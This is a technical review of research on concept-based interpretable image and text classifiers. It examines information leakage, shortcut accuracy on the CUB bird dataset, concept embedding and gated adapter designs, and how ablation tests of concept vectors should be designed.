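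A low CTL score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052 and another design, ECBM, had 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage, but a score computed only from the concept values can't detect them. CTL is also computed one concept at a time, so it misses information that two values carry only in combination.

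### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

In the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues set each attribute by majority vote within a species, so all birds of a species have the same attribute list. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that no two species share a list. A network could therefore recognise the species first, look up its list and get all 112 attributes right without examining any of them. CTL would not detect this shortcut, because it would be zero when the predicted values matched the labels exactly. The corrections in the original experiments also seem less impressive, because an expert who supplies attributes from such a list is partly revealing the species.

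Saralajew and colleagues compared the lists with the original annotations of each photograph. They matched on only about 82% of attributes, partly because legs may be hidden and males and females may differ. A network that predicted what is visible would therefore score about 82% against the lists. The concept bottleneck model they tested scored 95%, so it must often have predicted what is typical of the species.

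Next, they trained classifiers on the annotations for each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while the concept bottleneck model identified 73%. The 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because only one person annotated each photograph and a network may detect differences of degree that yes-or-no annotations can't record. But the gap is so large that the named attributes probably don't explain most of the model's success.

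To find the source of the rest, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept value could draw on. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from those values:

| What each concept value can draw on | Attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 96% | 72% |
| One patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90% | 43% |
| One patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84% | 32% |
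| One patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76% | 16% |

Small patches make some attributes harder to recognise, which explains part of the decline. But between the first two rows, attribute accuracy falls by only 6 points, while species accuracy falls by 29.

A network restricted to patches can still use the wrong one. With the majority-vote labels, the patch that decided a head attribute was near the correct part of the head 80% of the time, but for body attributes the patch was near the correct part only 18% of the time. The network often used the head instead, because the head is a good clue to the species and the species determines every label. With annotations for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes. In the terms of the first section, an axis that relies on the wrong part has a readable name but fails proof of use.

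*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that leakage of extra information about the task can be useful if it is well controlled and the concepts are incomplete, but that leakage of information about one concept into another is always undesirable. Saralajew and colleagues similarly want to identify every source of extra accuracy before anyone credits that accuracy to the concepts, but they don't want to remove all of these sources.

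### Wider codes for each concept

Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, give each concept a vector in place of a single number. As Parisini and colleagues describe them, the network uses the image to compute two vectors for concept i, **c**ᵢ⁺ for "present" and **c**ᵢ⁻ for "absent", along with a probability pᵢ that the concept is present. The classifier receives the mixture

**c**ᵢ = pᵢ **c**ᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) **c**ᵢ⁻

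To correct a concept, a person sets pᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors.

Suppose the "present" vector for red wings is (1, 0.8) for a photograph of a cardinal and (1, −0.8) for one of a tanager. The first number represents the concept, and the second distinguishes the species. Setting p to 1 for the tanager now does no harm, because the correction keeps the second number. But the person sees only p, not the unnamed number that distinguishes the two birds.

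The extra room improves accuracy. In tests by Saralajew and colleagues, a concept embedding model identified 77% of the birds, compared with 73% for a concept bottleneck model. With annotations for each photograph, the figures were 68% and 58%. Parisini and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that removing up to 90% of the bird attributes hardly affects these models' accuracy, which suggests that their predictions depend little on the attributes.

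The models lose the link between the visible probabilities and the answer. From the probabilities alone, a linear classifier identified 70% of the birds, or 52% with annotations for each photograph, so part of the decision can't be recovered from what a person sees. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird an attribute refers to, its probability fell by only 0.034 on average. The predicted species changed in 19% of cases, so someone relying on the probabilities would often have seen much the same explanation for a different answer.

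Good results from corrections are weaker evidence here than in an ordinary bottleneck. Training includes random corrections, so the network can learn to put more information about the label into whichever vector a true correction will select. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and a model with more of it may respond better to corrections.

### Concepts whose weights depend on the image

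A third design also gives each concept a vector, but uses it to set how much the concept counts. This is the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) from *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025). It has no concept labels, so people have to work out afterwards what its concepts mean.

For each concept j, the model computes a vector **c**ⱼ of 128 numbers from the image and compares it with a learned prototype **t**ⱼ. The closer the match, the more likely the concept is to be on:

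πⱼ = σ(**c**ⱼ · **t**ⱼ), and ĉⱼ is 1 with probability πⱼ and 0 otherwise

A small network φᵢ for each class i then turns the same vector into a weight, and the class with the highest total wins:

wᵢⱼ = φᵢ(**c**ⱼ), and scoreᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ĉⱼ

Training rewards the model for predicting the label and for reconstructing the image from the vectors of the active concepts. It also keeps each concept's average activity near a set rate. If the rate is 20%, a concept should be clearly on for about a fifth of the images, rather than having a 20% chance of being on for every image.

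De Santis and colleagues tested the model on seven datasets. In the table, the ordinary network has no concepts, and F1 measures how well the learned concepts match human-labelled ones where those exist (1 is perfect):

| Dataset | Concepts | LCBM accuracy | Ordinary network | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, odd or even | 10 | 97.3% | 98.6% | 0.88 |
| Sum of two digits | 10 | 75.4% | 73.5% | 0.81 |
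| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 81.3% | 81.5% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 57.9% | 59.5% | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 57.8% | 57.6% | – |
| Skin lesions | 14 | 81.8% | 82.2% | 0.58 |
| Birds (CUB) | 112 | 60.5% | 68.0% | 0.55 |

Accuracy falls by 7.4 percentage points on birds, although the paper describes the loss as never more than 1–2%. With a stronger image extractor, the gap on birds shrinks to 0.6 points. The F1 scores come from matching learned and human concepts one to one, which is stricter than taking the best of 20 axes, which Guo and colleagues did for CATS Net. The model learned to distinguish the ten digits, although its only labels were "odd" and "even".

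To test whether people can understand the concepts, a study asked 72 participants to find the odd image out among images of one concept, choose another image that belongs, and name the concept in a word or two. They did considerably better with LCBM's concepts than with those of BotCL, an earlier unsupervised model. However, the study used images that activate each concept most strongly, and such images can mislead, as they did with VGG-16's apparent animal dimension. Some LCBM concepts are also clearly about scenery, such as one on CIFAR-10 that groups images of different animals and objects against dark backgrounds.

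### Can anyone read weights that change with every image?

For a single image, LCBM's arithmetic is easy to follow. If the concepts "wing" and "beak" are on and their weights for junco are 2 and 1, junco scores 3, and two thirds of that comes from "wing". In another image, the weight of "wing" for junco may be −1. Both explanations are correct, but neither shows how "wing" affects the junco score in general. An ordinary concept bottleneck model uses the same weights for every image, so a person could look this up once.

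The linear form also restricts the model very little. Suppose a single concept were on for every image. The score for class i would be φᵢ(**c**₁), the output of a neural network whose input is 128 numbers computed from the image. This could be almost any classifier, and its explanation would always be that concept 1 was present. The limit on average activity discourages that extreme, but with 30 concepts, each on for a fifth of the images, about six are still active at a time. Although the on-off list has only 30 entries, the vectors of six active concepts contain 768 numbers in total, more than the 512 features that the ResNet18 image extractor produces.

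Changing a concept has a more predictable effect than this suggests. Switching off an active concept removes exactly the contribution that the explanation shows. Switching on an inactive one replaces its vector with the prototype, which adds φᵢ(**t**ⱼ), the same value for every image. Printing all these values in advance would meet the first section's standard for predictable effects.

To test directly how much the changing weights matter, a researcher could also replace each active concept's vector with its prototype and measure accuracy again. If accuracy hardly fell, a fixed table of weights would describe the model well, but a large drop would mean that much of the decision depends on image-specific details that the concept's name doesn't convey.

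### Concepts whose weights come from their names

Du, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, make the weights depend on the concepts' wording, so that people can replace the concepts later. A language model first writes a list of short descriptions for the classes, such as "a central quad or lawn" for a campus. CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text, scores how well each description fits each image, and a concept predictor learns to reproduce these scores. CLIP also turns each description into a text vector **t**ⱼ. A hypernetwork h, with two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons, turns that vector into one weight per class:

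W = sparsemax_τ(h(**t**)), and scores = q(x) W

Here **t** stands for all the text vectors together and q(x) is the list of concept values for image x. The function sparsemax subtracts a threshold from a class's weights and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the rest add up to τ. With raw weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 and τ = 1, the threshold is 0.4 and the final weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With τ = 0.1, only the first concept survives. (The main text of the paper describes the effect of τ the other way round, but the algorithm and the training schedule agree with this example.)

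The table shows accuracy with CLIP's large image network as the extractor and about 30 active concepts per class. The standard model has no such limit. For the last column, Du and colleagues replaced the whole concept list with one written by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, without retraining:

| Dataset | Standard model | Flexible model, original concepts | Flexible model, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
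| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.0% | 83.6% | 62.3% |
| Birds (CUB) | 85.2% | 80.5% | 23.1% |
| Places365 | 55.7% | 51.4% | 37.2% |
| ImageNet | 84.1% | 80.6% | 51.7% |

The new concepts work far better than chance, so the hypernetwork has learned something general about how descriptions relate to classes. But accuracy drops a lot on every dataset except CIFAR-10. In one case, the model misclassified an indigo bunting, a bright blue bird, because the new list didn't include "blue". Du and colleagues report that one epoch of fine-tuning adapts the model to a new list, and they advise caution with such lists for fine-grained categories.

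Fixing the list also fixes the weights, which are the same for every image. A person can print them as a table, which isn't possible with LCBM. The table is easier to follow because no weight is negative.

Changing the list, however, can change the weights of the concepts that stay on it, because each concept's weight depends on the others. In the example with τ = 1, adding a fourth concept with a raw weight of 0.9 raises the threshold to about 0.57. The first concept's weight drops from 0.6 to 0.43 and the second's from 0.4 to 0.23, although their wording is the same. The model also rescales the new list's text vectors and raw weights to match the average and spread of the original list's, so even the raw weights can shift. Someone who has learned to read the old table therefore has to interpret the new one from scratch.

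Readable weights also don't guarantee readable concept values. The flexible model gets its values by the same method as the label-free model that leaked strongly. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an even more basic problem with linear classifiers on top of large concept lists. If φ(x) stands for the image features and W for a good ordinary classifier, then even with random concept weights W_C there can be final weights W_F such that

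W_F W_C φ(x) ≈ W φ(x)

With at least as many concepts as features, the random layer usually preserves all the information in the features, and the final layer can undo it. The model would then be accurate even though every concept name was meaningless. Limiting each class to a few concepts makes it harder for a model with meaningless concept names to be accurate, which is one reason to prefer a sparse table even if it lowers accuracy somewhat.

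Shi and colleagues' own model converts both the image and the class name into values for the same list of named concepts, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the largest products, without a separate linear classifier. With five concepts per decision, it averaged 71% accuracy over four datasets. It was about 4 percentage points less accurate than CLIP when trained on the target dataset, and about 10 points less accurate when applied to new datasets without such training.

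The multiplication is the same operation as gating in CATS Net, except that every position has a name. A large product for "water" could therefore show that a lifeboat classifier relies on the sea. But the training labels come from an object detector and a text model, not from people, so someone would still need to cover the water in the photograph and check that the value for "water" falls.

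## Gated Concept Adapters: unnamed concepts tested by removal

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) present a text classifier that learns its own concepts, without the human labels that a concept bottleneck model needs. The classifier produces concepts from the text and then applies gates to them, whereas in CATS Net the concepts set the gates. Its concepts therefore describe the evidence in one text, while the question the classifier answers stays fixed.

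### From tokens to a prediction

The classifier starts from a pretrained Transformer, the standard type of network for text. A Transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. Ranjbar and colleagues attach a small module, called an adapter, to each layer they select. Leaving out constants, an adapter turns a token's list **h** into concept activations **c** as follows:

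**z** = ReLU(W₁**h**), then **r** = W₂**z**

**g** = σ(W₃**r**/τ), then **c** = **g** ⊙ **r**

The list **z** is much shorter than **h**, so the adapter can't copy all of **h**. The raw concept activations are in **r**, and their gates, which lie between 0 and 1, are in **g**. The constant τ sets how sharply the gates open and close.

The adapter then pools the tokens into one summary per layer, giving each token *t* a share αₜ that depends on its own gated concepts:

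**c**_layer = Σₜ αₜ **c**ₜ, with αₜ = exp(**v** · **c**ₜ) / Σᵢ exp(**v** · **c**ᵢ)

Suppose a layer has only two concepts, one for apologies and one for time. In "sorry about yesterday", the token "sorry" has raw activations [2, 1] and gates [0.9, 0.1], and multiplying them gives [1.8, 0.1]. The token "yesterday" has raw activations [0, 2] and gates [0.5, 0.2], which gives [0, 0.4]. If we ignore "about" and give "sorry" a share of 0.8 and "yesterday" a share of 0.2, the layer's summary is [1.44, 0.16].

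The prediction head computes, for each label *k*, how much each layer ℓ counts (a share aₖℓ). It then adds up the concepts *j* with one set of weights per label:

scoreₖ = Σ_ℓ Σⱼ aₖℓ c_ℓⱼ wₖⱼ + bₖ

Each product in this sum is the support that one concept at one layer gives to the label. If the layer in the example has a share of 0.75 for "remorse" and the apology concept has a weight of 1.5, the concept's support is 0.75 × 1.44 × 1.5 = 1.62. A negative activation with a negative weight also supports a label.

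The Transformer's own signals pass from layer to layer unchanged, but the head receives only the concept summaries. In the RoBERTa-based emotion classifier, 12 layers with 56 concepts each produce 672 numbers per text. RoBERTa uses 768 numbers to represent a single token, so this bottleneck is fairly wide.

The gates also help to fix the axes, unlike in CATS Net. Each gate multiplies one concept, and rotating the concepts before this multiplication generally gives a different result from rotating them after it. The network's behaviour therefore fixes the axes much more tightly, but it leaves the scale and sign of each concept open, and the axes can still be meaningless.

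### What the penalties prevent

The task alone gives the network little reason to keep its concepts tidy. Ranjbar and colleagues therefore add up to six penalties to the usual error, each multiplied by its own weight λ:

L = L_task + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L_excl + λ₃L_gate + λ₄L_orth + λ₅L_intra + λ₆L_use

| Penalty | What it measures | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| L₁, sparsity | Average size of the activations, \|cⱼ\| | Many weakly active concepts |
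| L_excl, exclusivity | −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is concept j's share of the text's total activation | Evidence spread thinly over many concepts |
| L_gate, gate sparsity | Average value of the gates | Gates that stay open for every token |
| L_orth, redundancy | Average squared correlation between pairs of concepts | Several concepts that duplicate one cue |
| L_intra, coherence | Squared distance of tokens from the average of all tokens with the same strongest concept | One concept that responds to unrelated phrases |
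| L_use, usage | Mainly, how similar the concept use of texts with the same label is, beyond a margin | Reliance on the same few concepts for every text |

Sparsity and exclusivity overlap, but a network can reduce L₁ by scaling down all activations and enlarging the later weights to compensate. This doesn't improve exclusivity, which depends only on the activations' relative sizes. The usage penalty partly opposes both, and Ranjbar and colleagues turned it off for emotions and verb prediction.

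On emotions, the sparsity penalty, L₁, did the most to concentrate activation in a few concepts. The ten most active concepts accounted for 6.8% of the total activation without any penalties and 13.0% in the chosen version. Removing only L₁ lowered this share to 7.6%, while removing any one of the other penalties kept it at 12% or more. None of the penalties is based on anything a person would recognise, so they can make concepts few and distinct without making them understandable.

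### Names from typical phrases

Ranjbar and colleagues name the concepts after training. For each concept at each layer, they collect the phrases that activate it most, phrases from the opposite end of its range, and example texts. Two language models propose names from this evidence, and a third chooses the final one. For example, one concept that supports "remorse" is named "Apology", and its phrases include "i'm sorry".

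Three automated passes audited the names by scoring 100 packets per task from 1 to 5 on supporting evidence, coherence and specificity. A name met the standard if at least two passes gave it 4 or more for evidence, 4 or more for coherence and 3 or more for specificity. This was true of 65% of names for emotions, 68% for news and 62% for toxicity. The passes agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67, 0.64 and 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

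Some names did not fit their concepts. One news concept was named "Politics" although its main evidence included "knee" and "Champions League". An emotion concept was named "Rock Beats" because of phrases about rock-paper-scissors at the opposite end of its range, while its own end contained "welcome" and "congrats". Naming a concept from the wrong end is a risk whenever its sign is arbitrary and both ends can carry meaning.

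No people took part in the audit, and the automated auditor read the same kind of evidence that the names came from. A high score therefore shows that a name summarises that evidence, which may itself be misleading. A stricter test would give people only the name and ask them which of two new texts activates the concept more.

### Accuracy and removal

Ranjbar and colleagues test whether the head relies on particular concepts by removing them. They rank the entries by support, set the highest to zero and run the head again. They then compare the drop in the label's probability with the drop after removing the same number of random entries. On emotions, they remove the top ten entries for each correct label. In one example, this lowered the probability of amusement for the comment "Lol! But I love your last name though" from 0.87 to 0.11.

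| Task and measure | Without concepts | With concepts | Drop, targeted | Drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, macro-F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.283 | 0.001 |
| Toxicity, F1 on the main label | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.347 | 0.003 |
| News topics, accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% | 0.396 | 0.001 |
| Missing verb, accuracy | 52.7% | 50.8% | 0.316 | 0.004 |

Macro-F1 weights all 28 emotions equally, and the rare ones had the largest drops. F1 fell by 0.124 for the eight emotions with fewer than 100 test examples, compared with 0.029 for the two most frequent. The concept penalties don't seem to have caused the drop, because the same adapters without them reached a macro-F1 of only 0.451. When Ranjbar and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa on the emotions first, froze it and then added the concepts, macro-F1 rose to 0.509.

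The verb test is a cloze test in which the language model Qwen fills in a missing verb from its whole vocabulary. The concept version was slightly better at auxiliaries such as "been" (65.6% against 64.3%) but worse at other verbs (38.8% against 43.4%). In "we do not want to … hateful", it ranked "be" above the original "sound". The concepts seem to convey the grammar of the gap better than the exact word. Because this task has no simple formula for support, Ranjbar and colleagues ranked concepts by activation times gradient. Targeted removal changed the predicted word in 36% of cases, compared with 3% for random removal.

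### How much a targeted drop proves

The main limit, which Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge, is that a large gap between targeted and random removal shows that the model relies on a dimension, but not that the dimension is a clean concept. The formula for the score suggests that the test is even more limited. As long as the layers' shares don't change, removing the apology entry from the earlier example lowers the remorse score by exactly its support, 1.62. The head has no input other than the concepts, so it has to rely on some of them. A positive gap is therefore almost guaranteed, and only its size is informative.

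Random removal is also an easy comparison to beat, because ten entries are 1.5% of the 672, many entries are close to zero, and some count against the label. Removing random entries with equally large activations would be a fairer control.

Adapters trained without the concept penalties are a better comparison. On news topics, the gap between targeted and random removal was 0.395 with the penalties and 0.049 without them, so the penalties concentrated the evidence in a few removable concepts. On emotions, the gap was larger without the penalties (0.368 versus 0.282), even though the concepts learned without them were more redundant and their use more diffuse, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how readable the concepts are.

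Concepts can also be partly removed. For toxicity, Ranjbar and colleagues froze the trained model and learned one multiplier per concept and label, plus a small constant per label, to make the model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. Replacing one identity term with another then changed the main score by 0.24 on average instead of 0.45, while F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698. Nobody chose the concepts by name, so a set of concepts can help control a model before anyone understands them.

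### Removing numbers from a CATS Net vector

Removing one of the 20 numbers in CATS Net would mean something different, because it would change the question the classifier answers without changing the evidence it is given.

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) provide a closer precedent in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*. Their network takes an animal and a type of property, such as its category. It turns the type of property into a task vector, which modulates the animal's representation. They set units of the task vector to zero in every combination and weighted each combination by p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy that remained. A unit is important if the combinations with high accuracy nearly always keep it or nearly always remove it. Many units with high values had little importance. Testing combinations matters because removing a second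 unit can reverse the damage from removing the first.

Each concept's twenty numbers have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. With stored image features, testing all of them on 1,000 photographs would take roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor could do in minutes.

Choosing a replacement for a removed number is harder. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and lists alternatives such as the average. In the gated adapters, closed gates and the sparsity penalty make values near zero common. Nam and colleagues trained their network on a "null task" coded as zeros, so zero had a meaning there too. CATS Net has nothing comparable. If the seventh number lies between 2 and 4 in all 1,000 vectors, with an average of 3, setting it to zero produces a vector unlike any the network has trained on. The resulting errors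 would reflect both the importance of what is missing and the strangeness of the new input, a problem that *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) warns about in deletion tests. The average is a better replacement, and it also gives the same result if someone shifts or stretches an axis and adjusts the CA module to compensate.

The test should remove only a few numbers at a time, because removing many can hurt performance even when they are chosen at random. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting a random third of the directions in one layer of a small language model cut its performance by 42% on a bracket-matching task, though by only 2% on another task. Removing ten of CATS Net's 20 numbers would delete half the vector. If the test removes three, there are only 1,140 possible sets, so a researcher could use half the photographs to choose a set and the other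 half to compare it with every other set.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| A few numbers cause most of the loss, more than in rotated copies of the space | The classifier relies on particular axes, which are worth trying to name |
| All the numbers matter about equally | The information is spread over the axes, so single numbers are unlikely to be readable |
| Single removals do little, but some pairs do a lot | The numbers back each other up, and testing them singly would understate their role |
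| One number matters for spoon, hammer and bus but not for apple | "Metal" is a candidate name, to be tested on suitable photographs |
| Networks with frozen random vectors give similar results | The reliance isn't evidence of learned concepts |

The last comparison is essential because every number in a random code may help the CA module identify which category it has received. Removing one could therefore hurt performance a lot, even though the number has no meaning.

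The test should also count errors on matching and mismatched photographs separately, because the kind of error is informative. If removing the seventh number from the lifeboat vector makes the classifier start answering Yes for seashores, that number helped to separate boats from water. If the classifier answers Yes for everything, the removal has probably just broken it.

### Can gradient descent find unusable vectors?

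A vector found by search can also end up far from the ones a network trained on. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) showed this with a generator that writes reviews with chosen attributes, such as negative sentiment and a type of cuisine. During training, an encoder turns a real review into a code of 32 numbers per attribute. The code scales and shifts the generator's signals, much as in FiLM.

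To write a new review, the generator needs a code for the desired attributes. Plain classifier inversion looks for one by gradient descent, using the classifiers W that read the attributes *a* from the encoder's codes:

**z*** = argmin Σₐ CE(Wₐ**z**ₐ, desired labelₐ)

The search found codes that satisfied the classifiers, but the text generated from them was useless. On restaurant reviews with four attributes, accuracy was 41% to 47% across four language models, against about 42.5% by chance. Some outputs only repeated words such as "class" and "kids". The codes were 3 to 7 times farther from the training codes than codes that worked.

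The search minimises an error that depends only on the classifiers, not on the generator. Once a code produces the right labels, the search can lower this error further by increasing the code beyond a normal size, because doubling all its numbers makes these linear classifiers more confident. Penalising distance from the training codes raised accuracy to 58% for GPT-2 and 53% for a Llama model. A small network that predicts the average code for each combination of labels reached 68% and 82%, respectively.

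Guo and colleagues also find new vectors by gradient descent, but they compute the error on real photographs and pass it back through the frozen CA and TS modules that use the vector. If a vector produced nonsensical gates, the wrong answers would raise the error, which gradient descent works to reduce. The collapse that Bing and Shao found therefore doesn't directly apply here, and SEA-net's searches did find vectors that worked on new photographs.

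A milder form of the problem is still possible. CATS Net trains on 1,000 vectors, each with noise of up to 0.1 per number. If the vectors lie in a cube with sides of length 1, these noisy regions fill only about a hundred-billionth of it, so a search will almost always end outside them. Many vectors may fit two photographs of the new category and one of each old one. The error doesn't favour those near the trained vectors, and the repelling loss slightly favours those farther away. Sigmoid gates would limit the damage because they can't exceed 1, but gates that are plain weighted sums would have no such limit.

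The concern is greatest for the 95 vectors in the brain comparison, because the search fitted each one to a single picture. Researchers could measure how far these vectors lie from the 1,000 trained ones, add a distance penalty and see whether accuracy improves on other photographs of the same objects. But distance alone shouldn't decide the matter, because in SEA-net, categories such as bee and worm lay at the edge of the concept space even after full training, and a strong penalty could exclude the vectors for such categories.
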